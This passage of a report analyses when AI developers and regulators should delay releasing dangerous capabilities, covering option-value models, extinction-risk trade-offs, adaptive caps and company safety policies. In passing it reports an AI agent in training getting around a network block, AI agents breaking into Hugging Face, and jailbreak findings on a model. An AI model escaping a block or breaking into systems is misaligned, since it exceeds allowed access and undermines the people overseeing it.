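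Waiting also loses value if the hold never ends. Officials may keep a restriction in force after the evidence shows that the model is safe, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving it in place. If the chance of this is *s*, waiting is worth (1 − *s*) × 6.75, which is less than the value of immediate release once *s* exceeds about 30 percent. Smaller problems can also combine to make waiting worth less than immediate release. For example, a 15 percent chance of a permanent hold and a lasting loss of 1 from a weakened lead together reduce the value of waiting to 4.74.

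Withholding one technology can also give another a lead that is hard to reverse. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of early nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer than light-water reactors, but the developers of nuclear submarines chose light-water reactors. Private companies followed, and the other designs fell behind.

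A society that adopts a harmful technology early may find it hard to abandon, which favours waiting, but a government that bans one technology may entrench a worse one. Gans concludes that bans on use or research can cost more than measures that put a price on harm. He favours liability, which makes developers and users count possible harm as a cost of their own. But a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability works less well for the catastrophes that matter most here.

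### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth.

In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year adds *g* = 10 percent to everyone's consumption and carries a risk *k* of ending humanity. They should continue until

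value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g* / *k*.

The left side is the value of another year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the ratio today is about 6. He then tries two risk figures for *k*, both of which he calls "completely made up". If *k* is 1 percent, *g*/*k* is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for the ratio to reach 10. If *k* is 2 percent, *g*/*k* is 5, which is already below today's ratio, so they should never start.

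How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose income has doubled. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

- With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction.
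- With γ = 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a risk of 4 percent.
- With γ = 3, the AI should run for less than two and a half years, at a risk of 2 percent.

The results differ because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On Jones's scale, where death counts as zero, an average American's well-being today is 6. With γ = 2, it can never exceed 7, however high income rises. People who risk death for higher income therefore stand to lose 6 and gain at most 1. If their income would otherwise stand still, they should accept a risk of no more than one in seven. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and enough extra income can justify almost any gamble.

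Jones's second model is closer to a release decision. The whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. If they don't adopt it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which they should still adopt it.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent | The same, and mortality halves | Infinite income at once | The same, and mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
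| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. In the model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each added year is worth as much as the years that extinction would take away. Which figure in this table is relevant therefore depends on whether the AI would extend lives or mainly make people richer.

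Income also affects who would accept the gamble. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption. At an annual risk of 2 percent, running the AI is worthwhile for that person but not for the average American. If a developer in a rich country weighs the benefits by its own customers' preferences, it may wait longer than poor people elsewhere would want.

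Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the cut-offs.

All these figures compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. His formulas also imply that, with γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, postponing adoption by a year is no worse than adding 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The figure rises to about 0.7 points if the AI would also halve mortality. Across all six growth cases in the first two columns of the table, it ranges from 0.1 to 1.1 points.

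People who disagree about γ therefore disagree much less about a short delay than about a permanent refusal. One may accept a risk of 35 percent and another only 2 percent, but both should wait a year if doing so would lower the risk by two percentage points.

### People who die during the delay

Bostrom gives more weight than Jones to the people who would die during a delay. He writes about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and considers only the interests of those alive today. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it, so a high surgical risk can be worth taking. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die before then.

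In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true up to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The result depends on the 1,400 years. If successful AI would add only 20 years to the remaining 40, the cut-off falls to one in three.

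Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk during a delay. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 percent of its current value. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the year has to lower it by about two percentage points. That is several times the reduction needed under Jones's formulas, because Bostrom counts only people alive today, and those who die during the wait miss out on more than a thousand years of life.

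The best delay in his model is usually under ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Delays are longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year generally lengthens them, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that are a reason to hurry.

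For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, or in his words "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This postpones full release, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the comments on the paper's online version, a critic predicted that people would quote it as support for speed and forget its assumptions. The reply was that the focus on existing people is one component of a plausible ethical view, not a complete one. Bostrom also says in his preface to the online version that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, and that finding the best timing overall would require considering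 other factors.

Leaving out future generations determines the answer. If they count, extinction destroys far more than the lives of people alive today, while a delay of a few years still loses only the lives of those who die in the meantime. In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves mortality, a low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

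These findings concern technologies that would transform medicine or the economy. A developer deciding whether to release a model that finds software flaws would have to estimate the benefit of that release, rather than assume a gain of 1,400 years of life. The loss from delay would usually be far smaller.

### When nobody knows the probability

The calculations so far assume that the developer can state *p*. Suppose one expert puts it at 5 percent and another at 45 percent, and the developer trusts them equally. The first expert would release now, because release is worth 16.15 and waiting 8.55. The second would wait, because waiting is worth 4.95 and release −6.65. Averaging the two experts' values gives 4.75 for release and 6.75 for waiting, the same as if both had put *p* at 25 percent. As long as the test reveals the truth, doubt about *p* matters only through its effect on the average.

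But during a delay the developer may learn only which expert is right, not whether this particular capability is dangerous. The developer would then release if the first expert was right and withhold if the second was. That is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 8.5 = 3.8, less than releasing now, so better probabilities alone don't justify the wait in this example.

Sometimes experts can't suggest any probability they would defend. The OECD calls this "pure uncertainty" and considers the option-value framework still relevant, because waiting may reveal something about the probabilities. A developer can also turn the question around and ask how small *p* would have to be for immediate release to be right. Rearranging the inequality at the start of this section gives

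*p* < *b* / (1.9*d* − 0.9*b*).

With *b* at 10 and a perfect test, the limits are as follows.

| Harm per period if dangerous | Release now if the chance of danger is below | Never release, if it is now or never, above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 33% |
| 300 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.18% | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.018% | 0.033% |

Readers can use the table without knowing *p* precisely. If the harm might be 3,000, a developer that releases at once is claiming that the chance of danger is less than about one in 570, and outsiders can ask what evidence it has.

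When the possible harm is large, the loss from waiting hardly affects the decision, because it cannot exceed the benefit that access would have brought during the delay.

### When the harm has no limit

The limits in the table shrink towards zero as the possible harm grows. Critics of precaution object that someone can always imagine a larger disaster, so the argument would justify waiting for ever.

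The best-known version of this problem comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophes. If the probability of a loss falls too slowly as the loss gets larger, the expected loss is infinite, and almost any sacrifice to avoid it would be justified under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In one of Saphores and Carr's two models, expected damage also has no finite value once the amount of pollution is volatile enough.

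Option value justifies waiting only if a test could lead to release, and the larger the harm, the more dangers that test has to catch. Suppose the harm is 30,000 and the chance of danger is 1 percent. After a clean test, the developer should release only if the remaining chance is below one in 3,000, so the test has to catch about 97 percent of dangers. For a harm of 3 million, it has to catch 99.97 percent. If the harm is unlimited, no imperfect test is good enough, so the developer should withhold the capability whatever the test shows. The test then has no value, and the argument becomes a case for permanent refusal, which option value can't support.

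That case also has a problem, because an unlimited benefit leads to an equally extreme answer. In Jones's model with γ at 1 or below, infinite income justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that with a positive discount rate, early gains from faster growth can outweigh later extinction, even if that extinction is certain. When one side of the comparison is infinite, or nearly so, learning more about the other side cannot change the result.

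Both granting access and postponing it could lead to catastrophe. Advanced AI might cause a pandemic, or it might help stop one that would otherwise have killed as many people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict rule against catastrophic risk can forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. He still supports taking special care to avoid irreversible and catastrophic harms, as long as people also weigh the downsides of that care.

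In practice, a developer can set an upper limit on the harm it considers, such as the death of everyone alive, and say whether it also counts future generations. Although the limit will be enormous, it is finite, so a sufficiently good test can justify release. People who set different limits can then see how much of their disagreement about release depends on that choice.

### Would the argument delay every large change?

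Matthew Barnett objects that the argument proves too much. Like Aird, he says that every action is in a sense irreversible, but he adds that large changes are harder to reverse than small ones. The case for option value then seems to amount to a rule that people should generally delay large changes. If earlier generations had followed that rule, they might have delayed the industrial revolution and many kinds of social and moral progress.

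The reply was that people at the time could not have used the extra years to learn anything helpful. If they could have, a delay might have been right. The industrial revolution went well overall, but we know that only in hindsight, so it doesn't show that caution would have been unreasonable beforehand.

Barnett's objection defeats an argument from irreversibility alone, but not the argument with all five premises, because most of those premises would have been false of the industrial revolution. No research programme was about to show whether steam power would do more harm than good. No government could have stopped the others from industrializing, and people kept poor by a delay would have had no later chance to make up for it. Abolishing slavery was also a large change, and delaying it prolonged a grave and certain harm that people were already suffering.

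AI differs mainly in that developers can run tests and have some control over when they release. Those advantages support particular delays rather than slowness in general. Barnett was answering a claim that a 2 percent better chance of a very good future matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. If the 2 percent means two percentage points less risk of extinction, Jones's formulas with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth make the ten-year delay worthwhile, but only just at low levels of risk. If AI would also halve mortality, a ten-year delay might have to lower the risk by as much as seven points to be worthwhile. For a three-month test, a reduction of less than a fifth of a point would be enough.

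## Rules that keep a postponement from becoming permanent or pointless

A three-month test achieves nothing if nobody acts on the result. The argument's fifth premise is that somebody makes a real decision at the end of the wait. A developer can fail to make one whether the result is good or bad.

Let *s* be the chance that the developer withholds a capability although the test found it safe, and *e* the chance that it releases one although the test found it dangerous. In the standard example with a perfect test, waiting is then worth

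6.75 × (1 − *s*) − 4.5*e*.

Releasing now is worth 4.75. If the developer never holds too long, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of ignoring a danger is below about 44 percent. If holding too long and ignoring a danger are equally likely, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of each reaches about 18 percent. So even a developer with a perfect test should release at once if it has a one-in-five chance of mishandling each result.

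### How a short delay becomes a long one

A hold can become permanent without anyone choosing that. Suppose the capability stays useful or dangerous for six periods, and the testers always expect a conclusive answer in the next period. The table shows what the developer sees each time the test is delayed, with values counted from the date of each decision.

| Periods of use left | Release now | Wait one more period for a certain answer | Chance of an answer that justifies waiting |
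|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.7 | 27.6 | 14% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 23.2 | 16% |
| 4 | 8.6 | 18.3 | 21% |
| 3 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 29% |
| 2 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 56% |

Waiting looks better in every row, so a developer that believes the testers each time will extend the hold five times and then release in the last period, still without an answer. Valued from the start, this sequence is worth about 1.5, compared with 11.7 for releasing immediately.

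The last column assumes that the developer releases if the answer doesn't come. Justifying each extension takes a better chance of an answer than the one before, because less of the capability's useful life remains to benefit from it. But each missed date is a reason to think the chance is lower than the testers claimed.

A hold that ends on schedule whatever the tests show is usually easier to explain: the company has announced a launch, or a rival is about to. OpenAI came close to ending a hold this way with GPT-2, when it published the full model despite its partners' findings on extremist propaganda. Tests during such a hold can still improve the safeguards.

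### Acting on bad news

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, raises a more serious doubt, though it is about human extinction rather than AI release. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good argue for preventing extinction because survivors could still choose to end civilisation, while nobody could bring it back. The post argues that the people in a future bad enough to be worth ending would probably lack the power or the will to end it. If they had both, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?"

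The post quotes a similar point by Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering. He argues that leaving the decision to later generations works well if careful altruists are in charge, but that most bad outcomes would then already have been averted. Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because later generations will know more. A commenter warned that the title could mislead readers into thinking the post rejects option value in general.

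This argument is useful for AI release because the chance of acting on a finding may depend on what the finding is. In the standard example, a developer that always releases after good news but never withholds after bad news acts on three results out of four, yet its tests are worthless. Waiting is worth 2.25, the same as if it had learned nothing. A developer that ignored a random quarter of its results would do better, at 3.9.

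Developers may face the most pressure to release a model when its test results are worst, which may well make those results harder to act on. For example, a model that finds software flaws faster than any other is more dangerous than its rivals, but it is also worth more to customers and intelligence agencies.

But the comparison with extinction is weaker when a developer has kept its model in-house, because the developer only has to go on doing so, whereas people in a terrible future would have to organise something drastic. The comparison is closer after a hosted release, when responding to bad news means taking a product away from people who depend on it, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-4o for other reasons.

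### Whose option it is

Another commenter on the post observed that the argument works best when the person who keeps an option open is also the one who will use it. With AI, the developer usually decides, but most of the benefits and harms fall on other people.

A developer weighs its own revenue against the part of the harm that comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. In the standard example, a developer that keeps 30 percent of the benefit will want to wait for a perfect test only if it bears at least 26 percent of the harm. If it bears less than 10 percent, it would profit even from a capability it knew to be dangerous, so no test result could change its decision.

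A developer can also be too inclined to wait. If it keeps only 10 percent of the benefit but bears 30 percent of the harm, it will wait unless the chance of danger is below about 6 percent. For society as a whole, the threshold is 21 percent.

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models how a firm times its AI releases. The firm tracks a private measure of its technical position and reputation, which fluctuates randomly. It can reset this measure with a cheap, easily reversed patch or a more expensive, less reversible pivot, such as a new base model. The firm patches when the measure falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it rises to an upper one. It waits between the triggers because acting then would use up an option that may be worth more later.

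The firm also controls how often it publishes results about performance and safety. In the model, the firm does best by announcing short periods of silence just before a major step. Buhai predicts that published results will become less frequent and less varied before a big release, then surge when it happens.

The firm in this model maximises its own value, which depends on its technical position, public beliefs about it and the cost of publishing. Harm to outsiders matters only if it affects one of these. The firm may therefore delay for good commercial reasons and stop waiting when they disappear, whether or not anyone has learned how dangerous the product is. If Buhai's prediction is right, outsiders will get the least new information just before the steps that are hardest to reverse. In the model, the firm announces this silence in advance for reasons of timing, so the silence wouldn't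 be evidence that it was hiding a danger.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator could restrain a developer that would release too early, but usually knows less about the model than the developer does. Koh and Sanguanmoo work out what kind of rule suits such a regulator.

Their model follows a technology's level over time, meaning how far the firm has scaled it up. The technology is either good, in which case society gains more at higher levels, or bad, in which case society loses more. In each period the firm can raise the level or leave it alone, but can't lower it. People learn about the technology both as the level rises and as time passes.

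The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society would be, because it receives an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

The regulator can use taxes, caps or a mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", which the regulator sets as follows:

1. It works out what level it would choose in the current period if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.
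2. It makes that level the cap. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the cap, and may not go above it.
3. As information arrives, it works out the next cap in the same way. Good news can raise the cap, while bad news can leave it where it is. The cap never falls, because nobody can undo what the firm has already done.

With a perfect test in the standard example, the cap would be zero in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full release if the capability was safe and stay at zero if it wasn't. Suppose the firm would gain the full 10 from a safe capability, but lose only 5 when society lost 20. Without a cap, the firm would release at once, because it would expect 11.9 from doing so and only 6.75 from waiting. The cap makes it wait, and society then gets 6.75 instead of 4.75.

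#### The two theorems

Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule robust if it guarantees society the best possible minimum outcome, whatever the firm privately learns and however much it likes risk. Their first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is robust. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's best plan, and the limit reproduces that plan. If the firm knows more, it may stop below the limit. News bad enough to restrain a firm that likes risk would also have restrained the regulator, so society does at least as well as under the regulator's plan.

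A rule is time-consistent if, whatever the firm has done so far, the regulator can never find a replacement that would do at least as well with every possible firm and better with some. The second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both robust and time-consistent, provided that the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Some other robust rules have the same cap but add payments that encourage the firm to approach it. A regulator would later want to drop these payments, because they discourage a firm that has private bad news from stopping early.

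Premise 5 requires a time-consistent rule. A fixed release date is not time-consistent, because a regulator that received bad news the day before would want to cancel the release. A ban that makes no provision for good news has the same problem.

But the theorem assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society at every stage. It doesn't cover officials who fear blame or give in to lobbying, so it doesn't resolve the forum post's doubt about whether people will act on bad news. It also assumes that the regulator can see the level and enforce the cap, and that there is only one firm. If that firm is more cautious than society, a cap won't help, because it can't make the firm release anything.

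Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They don't argue for a pause in general. They think the pause that an open letter demanded in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had since done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

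OpenAI has since proposed something close to a moving cap, though on AI development rather than release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Shared standards would limit how far AI could exceed human abilities, and the limits would change as confidence in safety techniques grew. Before a model crossed each threshold, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards.

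The proposal leaves enforcement open. A regulator can't enforce a cap on a level it can't observe, and this level is hard to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check what OpenAI has published because those figures come from its internal code.

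### Small trials with a rule for ending them

A developer has options between full release and doing nothing, such as a limited pilot. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares deploying AI in a business now, running a limited pilot, and waiting for better models before deciding. Deployment has a large cost that the business can't recover, and the installed system may benefit little from later improvements in AI. A pilot is cheaper and earns nothing directly, but the business learns from it how to use AI well. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs.

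In the paper's illustrative example, today's models have a quality of 1, and next period's have an expected quality of 1.8. A business that only waits can deploy profitably only if quality reaches 2.5, while one that runs a pilot first needs about 1.7, because it learns to use what it buys better. If a system installed now would capture a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it would capture four fifths, immediate deployment is worth the most, at 0.358.

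The paper is about the adopter's own profits, and its author works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. A business can lose no more on a pilot than it spent on it. A developer testing a dangerous capability on real users has no such guarantee, because the harm may fall on other people and far exceed the cost of the trial. The model also treats what a pilot teaches as known, whereas a developer runs a trial because it doesn't know what it will find.

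One of the paper's recommendations that is still useful for release decisions is that a pilot should produce findings that will hold when the next model arrives. A trial that measures how long hospitals take to install fixes will still be informative a year later, but one that measures how users react to a particular chatbot's interface may not be.

The other rule is to decide beforehand what would turn the pilot into full deployment and what would end it. According to the paper, a pilot without such an "exercise rule" can become a recurring cost. In the standard example, a trial with 5 percent of users that would expose a danger nine times in ten is worth 6.22. If the developer will release to everyone afterwards regardless of the result, the same trial is worth about 2.4, half the value of releasing at once.

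### A release rule in five parts

A developer or regulator that postpones a release should therefore write down five things before the wait begins. Suppose the developer wants to offer the flaw-finding model from the beginning of this report as a hosted service.

1. The question to answer. "Is it safe?" is too broad for any test. "Can outside experts make the model write working attacks on hospital software despite its safeguards?" is narrow enough.
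2. The evidence that would settle it. The developer might give two outside teams 1,000 hours each and count any method that works repeatedly as a failure. It should choose this standard before seeing the results, since Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5 while looking at much the same finding.
3. The next step for each answer. If the teams find nothing, the developer opens the service to the public. If they find a weakness that it can repair, it repairs it and repeats the test. If they find one that it can't repair, only vetted defenders get access. The rule also has to cover an inconclusive result, which is often the likeliest.
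4. An expiry date. Ninety days after the start, say, the hold lapses unless somebody renews it and gives reasons.
5. A named decision-maker. One person or committee has to decide by that date, and outsiders should know who it is.

The expiry date is the hardest part to design. If the capability goes public automatically when the date passes, the developer only has to wait. If the hold renews itself, the rule permits the endless delay in the table above. A better rule requires a new decision when the date passes, and any renewal counts as a new postponement, with its own question and its own estimate of when that question will be answered.

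The rule also needs a default in case nobody decides. In the two-period example, release is the better default if the chance of danger is below one third, and withholding is better if it is above. Over a longer period, the case for withholding open weights by default is stronger, because the decision-maker can end a needless hold next month but can never undo a mistaken publication. For a hosted service, the default could be access for a limited group.

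The five parts don't guarantee a good decision. A developer can choose an easy question, or appoint someone whose bonus depends on the launch. But outsiders can see both problems in advance, which is hard when a company says only that it needs more time.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Both companies have written policies for dangerous capabilities, and neither is quite a release rule of this kind.

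OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

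The policy therefore sets out a question to answer, a next step and who decides. The evidence for a model's level can be fairly specific. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But the word "sufficiently" lets the company judge how strong the safeguards must be, and a hold has no set end date because it lasts until the company thinks it has met that standard.

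OpenAI acted quickly on the policy with Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

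OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which adds that the company's new monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing power. A company should revise a policy that experience has shown to be inadequate. But a company that can revise its policy during a hold can also change the standard after seeing the results. It could avoid the suspicion that it has done so by applying any looser standard only to later models.

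OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a stricter process. A model needs a safety review before each new stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its reviews can lead to a refusal to proceed.

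OpenAI has also shown that it can end a pause. After an AI agent in training got around a network block on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the halt lasted 11 days. Outsiders can't tell from that length whether the company had fixed the problem or had decided that it couldn't wait any longer. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A fixed length is useful, but it doesn't show what a company hopes to learn from the delay.

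As with Astra, a Critical rating didn't prevent the release of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI gave it to a few vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme over the coming weeks. This plan is a good test of premise 5, because if the first customers discovered a serious problem, OpenAI would have to stop an expansion it had already announced.

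Anthropic's original policy came closer to having all five parts. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. As in OpenAI's policy, the promised pause would have ended when the protections were ready.

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 and weakened the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and says the company had learned from more than two years of using it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July combines a safety roadmap with risk reports. It also includes provisions for the timing of those reports and for external reviewers, whose scrutiny should improve the evidence.

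However, the next step has become less definite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical newsletter post, thezvi calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Flexibility has some value, since the point of waiting is to respond to what one learns. But the more freedom a company keeps over its response, the less others can infer from its promise to wait. In both companies, the people who make the final decision also have a commercial interest in it.

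### Preparing governments to decide later

Governments could hold the option instead, but only if they are able to use it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that democratic governments should avoid restricting AI heavily now and build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to do so later. Their case has four premises:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
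- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military and civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology arrives.

Winter and Bullock treat regulation itself as hard to reverse. Legislators often write rules for a technology they don't yet understand, and the rules then outlast their usefulness. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

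The same reasoning applies to deregulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the ban would probably have closed off choices for years before Congress reversed it or replaced the state laws.

Most of the measures they recommend are meant to gather information. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, auditors would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. They estimate that an earlier US reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want governments to test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their weights from theft.

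Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. That reasoning would support almost any programme with a small chance of helping, so governments can't use it to decide which to fund first.

To the objection that a government with more power to regulate will regulate too soon or use its power against opponents, they reply that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. They also deliberately don't ask for wider emergency powers. But this limits what the government could do about a dangerous finding, because an agency with no authority to delay a model's release has no option to postpone it, however much it knows about the model.

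A more basic objection is that the release may happen before such a government is ready. If capacity takes years to build and open-weight models reach a given frontier level within four to seven months, several generations of models will be public by then. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a developer could probably have legally released a model like Claude Mythos Preview without warning. They also accept that delaying a release is useless once a foreign power has stolen the weights.

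Their proposal can still preserve choices about later, more dangerous models, which matter most on their premises. It does much less to preserve choices about capabilities that already exist. A government needs either an agreement with the developer or a narrow if-then rule already in force to postpone access to those, such as a requirement that developers notify an agency and wait a fixed number of days before publishing the weights of any model above a stated capability level.

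The Fable 5 suspension shows that governments can sometimes act fast with existing powers. Better preparation, such as an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, might have shortened the suspension or avoided it. But the government's order worked only because Anthropic still ran the model on computers it controlled. If the company had published the weights, the same order could at most have stopped new downloads.
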